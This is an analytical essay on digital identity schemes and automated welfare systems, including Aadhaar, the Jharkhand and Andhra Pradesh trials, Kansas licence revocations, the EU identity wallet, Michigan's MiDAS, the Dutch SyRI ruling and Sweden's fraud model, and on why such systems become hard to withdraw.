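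The losses add up even when each stage works well. If 99 per cent of people enrol, 98 per cent of those have their records linked correctly and 97 per cent of those pass the check, about 94 per cent get through. In a programme with 25 million members, nearly 1.5 million people would be left out. A government that reports only its enrolment rate would count only 250,000 of them.

### How Aadhaar checks a person

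India's Aadhaar is the world's largest digital identity system, with well over a billion people enrolled. Each has a 12-digit number linked to personal details, a photograph, fingerprints and iris scans. A ration shop sends the customer's number and fingerprint to the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the scheme. UIDAI tells the shop only whether the two match, as *Benchmarking Fast Data Platforms for the Aadhaar Biometric Database* (2015) explains. A second service also gives banks and other approved bodies the person's photograph and details, so she can open an account without gathering papers.

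According to *Comparative Analysis of Technical and Legal Frameworks* (2023), UIDAI records when each identity check took place, who requested it and what the result was. Under the Aadhaar Act of 2016, the requester must get the person's consent and tell her the purpose of the check. But her consent means little at a ration shop if she can't get food without giving it.

### From voluntary to compulsory

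Enrolment was voluntary when UIDAI issued the first numbers in 2010. Many poor Indians had no document that every office would accept, so the scheme was useful to them. Officials also hoped that it would remove invented and duplicate names from benefit rolls.

In 2013 India's Supreme Court ordered that nobody should suffer for lacking an Aadhaar number. In August 2015 it limited the use of Aadhaar to food rations and cooking fuel. Two months later it allowed a few more programmes to use the number, provided that this remained voluntary. One of them guaranteed rural households 100 days of paid work a year. According to *Aadhaar Card* (2017), the government then made the number mandatory for people applying to that programme.

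The 2016 Act gave ministries a legal basis for requiring an Aadhaar number from anyone who received a centrally funded benefit. In 2017 they required it for dozens of schemes, including free school lunches, while other rules required it for tax returns, bank accounts and mobile phones. Each new requirement gave people another reason to enrol, and as more people enrolled, the next ministry could more easily assume that everyone had a number.

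A digital identity can also become compulsory without any such rule, because the alternative gets too expensive to run. Suppose an office spends €200,000 a year on staff who check paper documents for 10,000 applicants, or €20 each. If 9,000 applicants switch to an app and all the staff stay, the cost rises to €200 for each remaining applicant. The manager then has a good reason to open the counter only one day a week, although the people still using it probably include those who cannot use the app. Governments sometimes back away from making an identity compulsory, as Britain has done with its identity schemes, but a counter can close without any public decision that could be reversed.

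### The Jharkhand experiment

The best evidence on what a compulsory identity check does comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. Private dealers there sell subsidised grain to households with ration cards, and some divert part of it to the open market. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied what happened when the state introduced Aadhaar fingerprint checks in the dealers' shops. The study covered 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. The state randomly chose 87 of them to start from the second half of 2016, and the other 45 waited until mid-2017. The economists measured leakage by comparing the grain the government sent out with what households reported receiving.

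The checks alone did not measurably reduce leakage, and the average household received as much grain as before. But in 23 per cent of households, nobody had an Aadhaar number linked to the ration card when the experiment began. These households lost about 10 per cent of the value of their grain, and more of them received nothing.

A fingerprint shows who came to the shop but not how much grain that person took home. A dealer can check a woman's fingerprint, record a sale of 25 kilograms and give her only 22. The check makes it harder for dealers to claim grain for customers who don't exist, but much of the theft may not have depended on such claims.

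Leakage did fall after July 2017, when the state began using the shops' electronic records to decide how much grain to send. For example, a hypothetical shop receives 10,000 kilograms a month and records sales of 8,500. The other 1,500 should still be in stock, so the state sends only 8,500 the next month. If the dealer has already sold the 1,500 illegally, he now has 8,500 kilograms for customers who are owed 10,000. They go short unless he gives up his illegal profit to make up the difference. Shops that had kept electronic records for longer had more missing stock, so the state cut their deliveries more.

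Most of the reduction in deliveries cut into what dealers had been diverting, but between a fifth and a third cut into what households received. The state suspended the deductions within months, after dealers and beneficiaries complained. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. They attribute much of the harm to how the state managed the change, which suggests that the state could have avoided some of it by writing off old stock balances first and making the transition more slowly.

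In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and several colleagues object that public summaries of the results gave the impression of experimental evidence that the checks reduced leakage. They are right about the randomised part of the study, which found no such effect. The evidence of a reduction comes from comparing periods before and after the state changed its deliveries everywhere at once. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, but the sudden fall in deliveries and leakage is still hard to explain without the new rule. The before-and-after comparison also shows that the savings came from better sales records, which the state could perhaps have collected with a card or a code sent by text message.

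Jharkhand also cancelled about 6 per cent of ration cards in the study area between 2016 and 2018. The same team traced a sample and found that nearly nine in ten had belonged to real households. This shows that few of the cancelled cards were fakes, but it doesn't measure wrongful cancellations, because some of the households may have moved or stopped qualifying. In September 2017 an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in Jharkhand months after her family lost its ration card, which had not been linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said she had starved, while officials blamed malaria.

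### Better payments in Andhra Pradesh

An earlier trial by the same economists had a much better result. *Building State Capacity*, by Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, studies the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, which introduced biometric "Smartcards" for pensions and for wages under the rural jobs scheme. The state introduced the cards in random order across 158 sub-districts with 19 million people. Wages under the jobs scheme arrived faster and more predictably, and leakage fell by about 40 per cent. People did not lose access to the scheme, and the time workers saved was worth about as much as the Smartcards cost.

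The difference may be that Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who could not pass the check, such as workers without a card. The state never fully introduced the system, and after two years about half of payments still went out without a fingerprint. This left dishonest officials some opportunities, but the programme became less corrupt anyway.

The trial does not isolate the effect of biometrics, because the state also moved payments from post offices to bank agents in the villages, which probably accounts for much of the gain in speed. Wages also pose a different problem from grain, because an official who invents a worker needs a false identity to collect the money, and an identity check directly counters that kind of theft.

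### The Supreme Court's limits and what followed

In September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one. The majority allowed the government to require an Aadhaar number for welfare benefits and tax. It struck down the rules that made people link their bank accounts and mobile phones to it, and stopped private companies from demanding it under the Act. Schools could not make it a condition of admission, and no child could lose a benefit for lacking it. The court also said that genuine beneficiaries should not lose benefits because an identity check failed.

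UIDAI's head told the court that about 12 per cent of checks for government services failed. A customer could often try another finger or return the next day, so the share of people who lost their benefits was far lower. But the same people tend to fail repeatedly, because age and manual work wear down fingerprints.

In 2019 Parliament again let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar checks, provided the customer volunteered and had other ways to prove identity. In January 2025 the government allowed other private organisations to apply to use the checks for purposes in the public interest, also on a voluntary basis. Each change added places where Aadhaar was the easiest option, but nobody regained a general power to require it.

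For welfare, the alternatives to Aadhaar narrowed. The Act requires agencies to offer people without a number another way to identify themselves. In 2022 UIDAI told agencies that adults relying on this provision should also show that they had applied for a number, which made the alternative a temporary measure for people waiting for Aadhaar. From January 2024 the government made an Aadhaar-based system the normal way to pay wages under the rural jobs scheme. If a clerk had linked a worker's number to the wrong bank account, her wages could fail to arrive even if nobody disputed her work.

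Keeping a ration card in India now requires repeated proof of identity. Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* (2026) reports a deadline for electronic identity checks, known as e-KYC, in the southern state of Telangana, where ration cards cover about 34 million people. In September the central government announced that it would disable 15.8 million "inactive" cards across India from October. Holders have three months to reactivate their cards by proving through e-KYC that they are eligible, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026).

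Many of those cards may belong to people who have died, moved or stopped needing cheap grain, and removing them would make the government's list more accurate. But an unused card can also belong to someone who is ill or working in another state. She then has to find out that the government has disabled her card and pass the same kind of check that may have kept her from using it.

The court's limits were most useful to people who could manage without the state's help. A customer with a passport can open a bank account without Aadhaar, but a family that needs subsidised grain has much less choice about using it.

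### Revocation in Kansas

An issuer can revoke a document years after someone properly obtained it. On 26 February 2026 the American state of Kansas invalidated driving licences whose gender marker did not match the holder's sex at birth, which affected transgender people who had lawfully changed the marker. The Kansas Legislature's *House Substitute for Senate Bill No. 244* (2026) took effect on publication, eight days after legislators overrode the governor's veto, with no grace period.

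Axios' *Kansas law voids trans IDs overnight* (2026) reports that some people received a letter only the day before their licences became invalid. A spokesman for the licensing agency put the number of invalidated licences at about 1,700, according to The Pitch's *Trans Kansans struggle with reality of Legislature’s cruelty*. Other states had restricted future changes to the gender marker, but Insurance Journal's *Kansas at Vanguard of Denying Trans Identities on Drivers Licenses* (2026) notes that Kansas also reversed past ones. Holders had to pay for the replacement, which cost $26 for a standard licence.

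The cancellations had nothing to do with how well these people drove. The agency could find them because its system showed who had asked to change their gender marker, according to the Kansas Department of Revenue's guidance page for drivers, *Gender Reclassification*. It used these records of lawful requests to select which licences to cancel.

According to the same guidance, police see a licence's status in a database that the department updates in real time. But the law, the letters and the database did not match. News From The States reports that the department sent letters to only some of the people affected, while others waited to learn whether theirs was coming. *Understanding the New Kansas Law Targeting Transgender People*, from the ACLU of Kansas, a civil liberties group that opposes the law, answers a question from someone whose letter said her licence was invalid while the state's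 website listed it as active. The statute had made the licences invalid at once, but the department later gave people until 25 March to change them, so a driver stopped in early March could not be sure which date applied to her.

Anyone who accepted the new marker could hand in their old licence without further paperwork and leave with a temporary one. Those who believed the state had made a mistake could appeal, but their licence stayed invalid during the appeal.

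Jamie Miller, who had a 2014 court order recognising her as female, did appeal the loss of her driver's licence. In August a judge found that Kansas had probably violated her right to due process by sending her confusing notices about how to appeal, according to The Advocate's *Kansas law voided her license because she's transgender* (2026). Kaminski (2026), in *One Kansan gets her driver's license back*, reports that she got her licence back before the wider case went to trial. Her success depended on how the state had handled her appeal, so it did not restore anyone else's licence.

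Johnson County Post's *Kansas judge allows transgender ID and bathroom restrictions to remain in place* (2026) reported on 3 December that Judge James McCabria had left the law in force while the wider challenge to it continues. He attributed many of the plaintiffs' hardships to other people's reactions rather than to the law. The state argued that the law protects public safety, and police witnesses said a mismatched marker might make a wanted person harder to identify, but the state struggled to give examples from Kansas. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the new licences reveal that the holder is transgender whenever she shows one to an employer or a landlord, and they plan to appeal.

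These were plastic cards, which still looked valid to a landlord or a bartender after the state had cancelled them. If a licence is on a phone, anyone who checks its status could learn within hours that it has been cancelled, before the holder has opened the letter.

### The European wallet

The European Union's digital identity wallet is a phone app for storing credentials such as an identity card, a driving licence or a disability certificate. Every member state is supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026, but most will be late. Only three of the 27 had delivered a wallet by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, says practically no country will meet the deadline. The European Commission is still working on the requirements for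 certifying wallets. A country can release an app before it is certified, which may explain why the two accounts differ.

Under the European Union law on the wallet, its use "shall be voluntary", and people who do without it must not face restrictions or disadvantages in public and private services or in finding work. This protects them more than a ban on outright refusal would, because a much longer queue could also count as a disadvantage. The law also requires services to keep accepting "other existing identification and authentication means". It does not guarantee a paper form or a member of staff, so a government might argue that a different app is enough. It also sets no maximum wait or minimum number of counters. Courts will have to settle these points once enough people use the wallet that alternatives start to close.

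Other parts of the law encourage that wide use. Any public body that requires electronic identification online must also accept the wallet. Large and medium-sized businesses in fields such as banking, health and energy must accept it too if they have to identify customers securely online. They have up to three years after the technical rules take effect to comply, and only have to accept the wallet when a customer asks. Very large online platforms have a similar duty. The wallet is free for individuals, and people who use several logins may well prefer it. The Commission must review take-up and usability within two years of the wallet's introduction, but the law does not require it to check whether the alternatives still work.

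The wallet protects users' privacy better than Aadhaar's central record of checks does. Without a user's permission, an issuer may not track where she uses a credential. A business must register what data it intends to request and ask for nothing else. Technical methods can further limit the data it receives, for instance by proving that someone is an adult without revealing her date of birth.

The law lists three reasons for revoking a wallet: the user asks for it, the wallet's security fails, or the user dies. But the credentials inside have their own revocation rules, so this list protects users less than it seems to. A government that wanted to copy Kansas could cancel the driving licence and leave the wallet valid.

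A security failure could shut out many more people at once. If a breach makes a country's wallets unreliable, the government must suspend them, and it must withdraw them if it has not fixed the problem within three months. Until it issued new ones, everyone who relied on a wallet would need the older ways of proving who they are.

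## Why these systems become hard to remove

Removing any conditional access system, including a digital identity wallet, and running the service without it takes money and time and causes disruption. These systems become entrenched because removal is usually easiest soon after launch and gets harder as staff, other agencies and the law adjust to them. Social scientists call this pattern path dependence.

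### Increasing returns

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses "path dependence" for processes in which each step makes another in the same direction more likely. His example is an urn holding one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next is two in three, and after a second red it is three in four. The mix eventually settles, but it could be almost all red or almost all black, and the first few draws influence the result far more than later ones.

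Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur four reasons why a technology can become harder to replace the longer it is used, and they apply well to a benefit agency's software. The software costs a lot to set up but little to use for each additional claim. Staff get better at working with it. It becomes more useful as other organisations connect to it. People who expect it to last make plans that depend on it, which helps it to last.

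Pierson argues that an alternative may need heavy new spending before it works as well as the existing system. The money already spent on the existing system is not a reason to keep it, because an agency that has paid €50 million for harmful software has lost that money whether or not it keeps the software.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis object that bad choices should rarely last if someone could have foreseen and avoided them, because investors will back an option that pays off later. Pierson accepts much of this for companies but thinks it applies poorly to politics. A claimant can't take her claim to a rival benefit agency, and when a complicated programme gives bad results, it is hard to tell which part caused them. Politicians also tend to focus on the short term. A minister who withdraws a system has to find the money now, while the benefits may come under a successor. Most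 political institutions also favour the status quo.

### New uses and dependent services

A system becomes harder to remove when function creep gives it new uses. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) calls such change "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". Each extension can look like a small step, so the public may never debate the change as a whole. For example, Aadhaar was voluntary in 2010, and people who enrolled then were not agreeing to make it a condition for school lunches.

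An essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues against treating function creep as an exception, because the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. If that is right, an agency should expect new uses from the start and allow for them when it estimates the cost of withdrawing a system.

Other services may also come to rely on a system's results. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes this for Dutch child benefit. When a municipality registers a birth, the record goes to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 a computer decided 77 per cent of cases without an official. The bank then notifies the body that pays a means-tested supplement, whose computers start preparing the next application.

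Even more depends on the income tax system. Computers decide about 90 per cent of the 11 million returns that Dutch people file each year, and the assessed incomes go into a national database that other agencies use for means-tested schemes. If the tax authority switched its system off, those agencies would lose the figures they need. Even a temporary disruption in one organisation can halt work in another.

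These links save parents a lot of paperwork but make mistakes harder to undo. Zouridis and colleagues found that when officials retracted a decision, they could not delete the code that recorded it and could only add a note that it was wrong. Programmers had added to the old software for so many years that even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest. An agency that wants to replace such software must first work out what the software does.

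### Discretion moves from officials into code

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how officials handling Dutch student grants lost their discretion over individual cases. Officials once knew many of the applicants and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. The offices began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But a computer can print standard decisions only if officials sort cases into standard categories, which requires the same facts about everyone. Automating one step therefore forced the agency to standardise the steps before it.

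By the early 1980s, officials could only accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law then set out the whole assessment in detail, and data-entry clerks replaced the officials. After that, restoring individual judgment would have required a new law and new staff.

The same thing happened with traffic fines. A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. After automation in 1990, the law no longer allowed this, and the collection agency had nobody to consider such a request.

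The remaining discretion passed to the software's designers. They decided what vague terms meant, and an administrative court rejected their reading of the rules on students' travel expenses. Designers can't make an exception for one applicant, as a lenient official can, without changing the system for everyone. That change can take a long time even after parliament has restored the discretion, as it did with the Australian penalties for job seekers.

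The older system also had serious faults. Officials gave some women smaller grants because they could sew their own clothes, and a department head turned down a student he had seen arrive by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research that found decisions were of much better legal quality when made with full support from expert systems. Anyone who wants to remove the software therefore has to explain how its replacement would avoid the old prejudices.

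### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which accused about 40,000 people of fraud in less than two years. It searched up to six years of records for discrepancies. According to Gilman, it also spread each person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, which is essentially the mistake Australia made with Robodebt.

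MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to the person's online account and gave them ten days to answer. Many of the accused had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to log in. If a person didn't reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, the software recorded fraud and ended their right to benefits. The agency demanded up to four times the original benefit, plus interest, and took the money from wages and tax refunds. Most people found out only after the 30-day appeal period had passed. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, as Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports.

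By 2014 enough cases had reached administrative judges to alert the agency. One judge wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". Gilman cites a newspaper report that agency managers complained about critical judges to a senior official, who then pressured the judges.

Michigan undid the damage in stages:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings, under pressure from the federal government, a lawsuit and the press |
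| 2017 | A new law required human involvement in fraud findings; the state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people |
| January 2024 | A court approved a $20 million settlement |
| November 2026 | A new computer system replaced the old one |

The agency estimated that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, but the $20 million settlement covers only those who had to pay or lost tax refunds without a chance to be heard, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts their number at about 3,000, which averages roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. A separate $55 million settlement, for people who had to repay benefits before their appeals were over, was still awaiting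 approval in April 2025. In a third case, two of the companies that worked on MiDAS settled with claimants for a total of $180,000.

### Lost staff and dependence on suppliers

When Michigan introduced MiDAS, it laid off a third of the agency's staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit. The agency then left more than 90 per cent of calls to its helpline unanswered. Cuts like these save money at first, but they remove the people who could run the service without the software. To return to human decisions, an agency has to recruit and train new investigators while still processing claims. Paper routes disappear in a similar way. MiDAS did not take in the data from recently submitted paper documents, and an office that has stopped handling forms needs new procedures and experienced staff before it can start again.

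Replacing a supplier is slow too. Michigan chose the consultancy Deloitte to replace MiDAS in November 2022, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022). FOX 17's *Deloitte to design and install new computer system* reported that everything should be working in 2025. The agency later postponed the benefits part to summer 2026, and it launched on 9 November 2026, four years after the state chose Deloitte.

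Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon* that the changeover closed the agency's website, phone lines and local offices for almost a week. Leaving the old system also burdened claimants, because those who missed the deadline for confirming that they were looking for work could do so afterwards but risked a late payment.

The agency said it replaced MiDAS because the ageing system struggled to process claims efficiently, especially during the pandemic. It did not cite the false accusations as a reason. The new system also has anti-fraud features, and *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that the state wants to automate routine work so that staff can spend more time on complex claims. That may well improve the service, but Michigan has replaced one outside supplier with another. Gilman warns that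 suppliers treat their software as a trade secret and that states often don't understand what they have bought. A state that doesn't understand its current system will find it hard to tell a new supplier what the replacement has to do.

### Savings are easier to count than harm

An agency knows how much it has recovered, but not how many people lost a home or a marriage because it accused them wrongly. Under MiDAS, Michigan's annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, reports that the growth of the penalty fund was presented to the public as an achievement. Most of the accusations that auditors reviewed were false, so much of the penalty money was probably taken from innocent people.

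New York's labour department says its fraud detection system for unemployment benefits prevented more than $36 billion in fraud. When state auditors asked for evidence, the department could not document the figure and refused to give them the data they needed to assess it. Some of the savings may be real, given the scale of organised fraud during the pandemic. But a large figure can help justify a system's budget even when it is unverified, and officials cannot weigh it against harm that nobody has measured.

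### When withdrawal pays

A simple inequality illustrates how these causes work together. Withdrawing a system pays when

*H* × *T* > *F* + *n* × *k*

Here *H* is the harm the system does each year, minus any advantage it has over its replacement, and *T* is the number of years it would keep running if it were not removed. The right-hand side is the exit cost, which is a fixed amount *F* plus *k* for each of the *n* services that depend on the system.

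Suppose a system causes €10 million of harm a year and would run for ten years. Removing it costs €30 million, plus €10 million for each service that depends on it, and one more service becomes dependent each year.

| Years since launch | Harm still to come | Exit cost | Does withdrawal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €100 million | €30 million | Yes |
| 2 | €80 million | €50 million | Yes |
| 3 | €70 million | €60 million | Yes |
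| 4 | €60 million | €70 million | No |

The harm is the same every year, but by the fourth year the disadvantages of withdrawing the system outweigh the benefits. Gathering good evidence of harm can easily take that long. MiDAS began in 2013, and the audit that found most of its fraud accusations wrong came in 2016.

The agency may also weigh the costs differently from the public. If claimants bear nine-tenths of the harm, the agency bears only €10 million of it at launch. Leaving the system would cost €30 million, so the agency has no financial reason to withdraw it at any point. Making the agency pay for its mistakes would change its incentives, even if the software stayed the same. These numbers are invented, and a real calculation would have to put a monetary value on losses such as a family's home. People could reasonably dispute that value.

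### The institutional ratchet

Dedyaev's July 2026 study tests whether American welfare systems tend to move from helping people towards controlling them, and whether they can move back. He calls the suspected pattern an institutional ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction.

He examined six systems at a total of fourteen points in time, using 52 documents. At each point he coded six parameters:

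- whether the system did what officials said it was for
- how well appeals worked
- how firmly the law tied people's rights to the system
- where humans oversaw it, and how much
- which results officials publicised
- who bore the cost of false positives

| System | What Dedyaev found |
|---|---|
| Unemployment fraud detection, New York | An emergency measure of 2020 became permanent, and appeals got worse |
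| MiDAS, Michigan | Automatic accusations, then a reversal forced from outside |
| Health plans for people on low incomes, Illinois | The law tied people's entitlements more closely to the system, which grew to cover about 80 per cent of recipients |
| Child welfare risk scores, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | No parameter moved in nine years of outside scrutiny |
| Support for young people leaving foster care, Washington State | Two laws reinforced its supportive purpose |
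| Homelessness prevention, Los Angeles County | No parameter moved towards control |

His first proposition is that the same system both helps and controls people, and that the balance depends more on how institutions set it up than on the type of software. The cases support this fairly well. Allegheny, Washington and Los Angeles all use risk scores but treat people very differently.

The second proposition is that systems drift towards control more often than towards help. Three of the six systems drifted towards control, and none moved towards help through ordinary management. Dedyaev concludes that the ratchet works only when a system can punish people, humans check its results late or not at all, and the law increasingly ties people's rights to it.

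His third proposition is that the drift happens because the results of control are easier to measure and use politically than the results of help. His best evidence is New York's $36 billion. But officials in Illinois did not rely mainly on punitive figures, and Los Angeles and Washington found ways to measure the homelessness they prevented. He therefore limits the claim to systems that impose penalties, and blames budget politics rather than any basic difficulty in measuring help.

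The fourth proposition is that reversal needs strong outside pressure and costs at least ten times as much as the original shift. Dedyaev contrasts the single administrative decision that started MiDAS's automatic accusations with the nine years and $20 million it took to reverse them. This somewhat overstates the contrast, because the accusations stopped within two years and most of the remaining time went on changing the law and compensating people. The sums of money don't show a tenfold difference either, since Gilman puts the cost of building MiDAS at $47 million, more than twice the $20 million settlement.

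New York is better evidence that outside pressure is needed. Auditors there had no power to enforce their findings, and a bill to change the system passed one chamber of the legislature but never got a vote in the other. Washington's two laws passed easily within four years, but they strengthened a purpose the system already had.

Dedyaev did all the coding himself, so nobody knows whether a second researcher would have made the same judgments, although he says he published the full codebook. He chose each of the six cases because it illustrated a particular part of the theory, so they can show that a ratchet exists but not how common it is. Changes that caused no dispute leave fewer documents, and he acknowledges that the study probably misses some of them.

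The paper also contradicts itself in places. It argues that crises alone do not cause the drift by comparing New York and Michigan as two systems that emerged from the pandemic, but its own table correctly dates Michigan's system, MiDAS, to 2013. That comparison therefore fails, though the rest of the argument draws on Los Angeles and Washington and does not depend on it. The paper also reports that Allegheny's officials began to publicise more supportive results, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that none of the six parameters changed there. The change may have been too small to affect the coding.

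### Los Angeles County puts the cost of error on the state

Los Angeles County started its homelessness prevention programme in 2021. A model uses records from several agencies to predict who is likely to lose their home, and staff then decide whom to help. If the model wrongly picks someone, the government spends money on a person who would have kept their home anyway, whereas people wrongly flagged in Michigan faced demands for thousands of dollars.

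The Los Angeles programme was under plenty of pressure to become harsher. California spent $24 billion on homelessness between 2018 and 2023 while the number of homeless people kept rising. Dedyaev gives four reasons why the programme still did not become more controlling: it has no penalties to impose, people exercise judgment before any decision, no law ties anyone's entitlements to the model, and outside researchers evaluate it continuously.

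Preliminary assessments suggest that the programme has substantially reduced homelessness, but the main experimental evaluation was still unpublished when Dedyaev wrote. The state also pays for only one kind of error, which is helping someone who would have kept her home anyway. Someone the model fails to flag gets no help from the programme and may lose her home.

Dedyaev describes MiDAS and the Los Angeles model as the same broad type of system. The comparison is loose, because MiDAS acted on discrepancies in people's records, while the Los Angeles model predicts a future risk. Their tasks also differ, since a programme that offers extra help can do without penalties, but an unemployment agency has to refuse some claims. The agency could still shift much of the cost of error from claimants to itself by continuing to pay them until it has heard their side.

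### Whether systems last because they work

Some systems may last simply because they are useful. Dutch child benefit, for example, reaches nearly two million claimants and requires little from most of them. Its many links to other agencies would make it expensive to remove, but there is no obvious reason to do so. Pierson warns against assuming that a system works well because it has survived, but survival is not evidence that it works badly either.

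The two explanations lead to different expectations about how an agency will respond to good evidence of failure. If a system survives because it is useful, the agency should repair or drop the part that fails. Michigan's agency had such evidence by 2014 but kept making automatic accusations until outsiders forced it to stop. Usefulness better explains the rest of MiDAS, which the state kept using for another eleven years after the accusations ended, presumably because it needed some way to handle claims. In New York, nobody outside the department can tell which explanation is right, because the department has withheld the data that would show whether the system works.

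An agency can test a system by asking whether it would choose that system again, knowing its record and with nothing already in place. Michigan came close to making that choice when it replaced MiDAS. It bought another automated system with protections against fraud, but its 2017 law still requires a human to take part in any finding that a claimant committed fraud.

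## How systems have been suspended or withdrawn

Michigan's agency stopped its automatic fraud accusations only under outside pressure, and most other known reversals also required it. A court forced the change in the Netherlands, a Swedish agency gave up a fraud model after journalists and a regulator examined it, and new political leaders in Britain cancelled two identity schemes. A government that suspends a system keeps the software and the law behind it, so it can restart the system, as Australia did with some of its penalties for job seekers in October 2026. Withdrawal is permanent, though parts of the system may still be used elsewhere.

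### The Dutch court ruling on SyRI

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (system risk indication), was a Dutch government tool for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Municipalities, the tax authority, the immigration service and a few other bodies could ask the minister of social affairs to combine their records. Software replaced the names with codes and gave each person points for signs of risk, such as claiming social assistance as a single person while receiving a health allowance for couples. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then saw the real identities of people who scored above a threshold and removed the hits they thought were mistaken. The rest became "risk reports", which the participating bodies could use for up to two years.

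A risk report meant only that someone was worth investigating, so it did not stop a payment by itself. But nobody had to tell people that the government had analysed their data or filed a report on them.

SyRI had a legal basis from January 2014. In March 2018 a group of civil society organisations sued the Dutch state, and The Hague District Court (2020) ruled in their favour 22 months later. It applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. A government may interfere with that right only if the law allows it, the aim is legitimate and the interference is "necessary in a democratic society". To be necessary, a measure must meet a pressing social need and strike a fair balance between its purpose and the intrusion it causes.

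The court accepted much of the state's argument. Both sides agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and the court found a pressing need for it, citing undisputed estimates that welfare fraud came to at least half a billion euros a year. The claimants said SyRI's projects had produced nothing useful, but the court replied that the state did not have to prove in advance that the tool worked. The court did not decide whether the law was clear enough.

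SyRI failed the fair balance test mainly because it was secret. The state would not reveal the risk model, its risk indicators or the data used in a particular project, and the judges could not see how officials had tested the model. People named in a risk report therefore could not contest it. Outsiders also could not check whether the model treated a low income or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud, which was a real risk because the state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem" districts. The analysts' check for false positives did not satisfy the court because their method was also secret.

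The other problem was the amount of data. The law listed the permitted categories, but the court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible". Each participating body decided whether a project needed the records it held, and no independent body assessed the combined intrusion into privacy before the project began.

The court found that SyRI's safeguards were too weak to rule out discrimination, but did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. The claimants therefore won without proving bias in a model they had never seen. This makes the ruling useful to people challenging other secret systems, although a government could respond by publishing its model and adding an independent review.

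### Profiling after the ruling

The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. But the court had struck down only the SyRI provisions. It left in force a separate section of the same act that lets public bodies share data to fight fraud, and said that using risk profiles does not in itself violate Article 8. It also refused to order the state to publish its risk models or destroy the data it had collected.

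Similar projects continued. *The Algorithm Addiction*, an investigation by the journalism group Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch programme Argos, found that agencies had singled out dozens of low-income neighbourhoods for data-driven checks. The data included water and electricity use, relationships, vehicles and debts. A single mother could attract attention for having a baby while on welfare. Some project plans mentioned a risk model for flagging addresses, which the reporters identified as the one from the childcare benefits scandal. In Zaandam, a mother of three said inspectors had searched the family's laundry and asked whether her husband was having an affair.

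Lighthouse Reports describes this as SyRI returning "despite ban", and one of the organisations that had brought the case agreed. That description slightly overstates the ruling, because the court had not banned all profiling, and only another lawsuit could have settled whether the later projects were lawful. Still, the court's objections to secrecy and to pooling so much data seem to apply to those projects. After the findings came out, the minister responsible, Carola Schouten, ordered an external review.

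The agencies, their cooperation agreement and most of their methods survived the withdrawal of SyRI, partly because most of their projects had not used it. According to the judgment, the steering group behind these neighbourhood investigations oversaw 160 projects between 2008 and 2014, and only 22 of them used SyRI or its predecessors.

### Sweden's model for parents of sick children

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, began using a machine learning model in 2013 to look for fraud. The model scored claims for a benefit that pays parents who miss work to care for a sick child. A high enough score automatically triggered an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

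In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of the model. They used the results of past investigations into people the model had selected and others the agency had picked at random. The random group shows how often different kinds of applicants make false claims. If, for example, men and women in that group had made false claims at the same rate, but the model sent twice as many women as men to investigators, a difference in honesty could not explain the gap.

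The reporters found that the model was disproportionately likely to wrongly flag women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a degree. It was also bad at finding men and rich people who had cheated.

Försäkringskassan said that the system fully complied with Swedish law, and that anyone entitled to the benefit would receive it whether or not the model had flagged them. That may be true of the final result, but it leaves out what an honest parent goes through during an investigation. The agency also refused to explain the model in detail, because people might use the details to avoid detection. In 2018 the government's social insurance inspectorate had already concluded that the model did not treat people equally, and the agency rejected the analysis.

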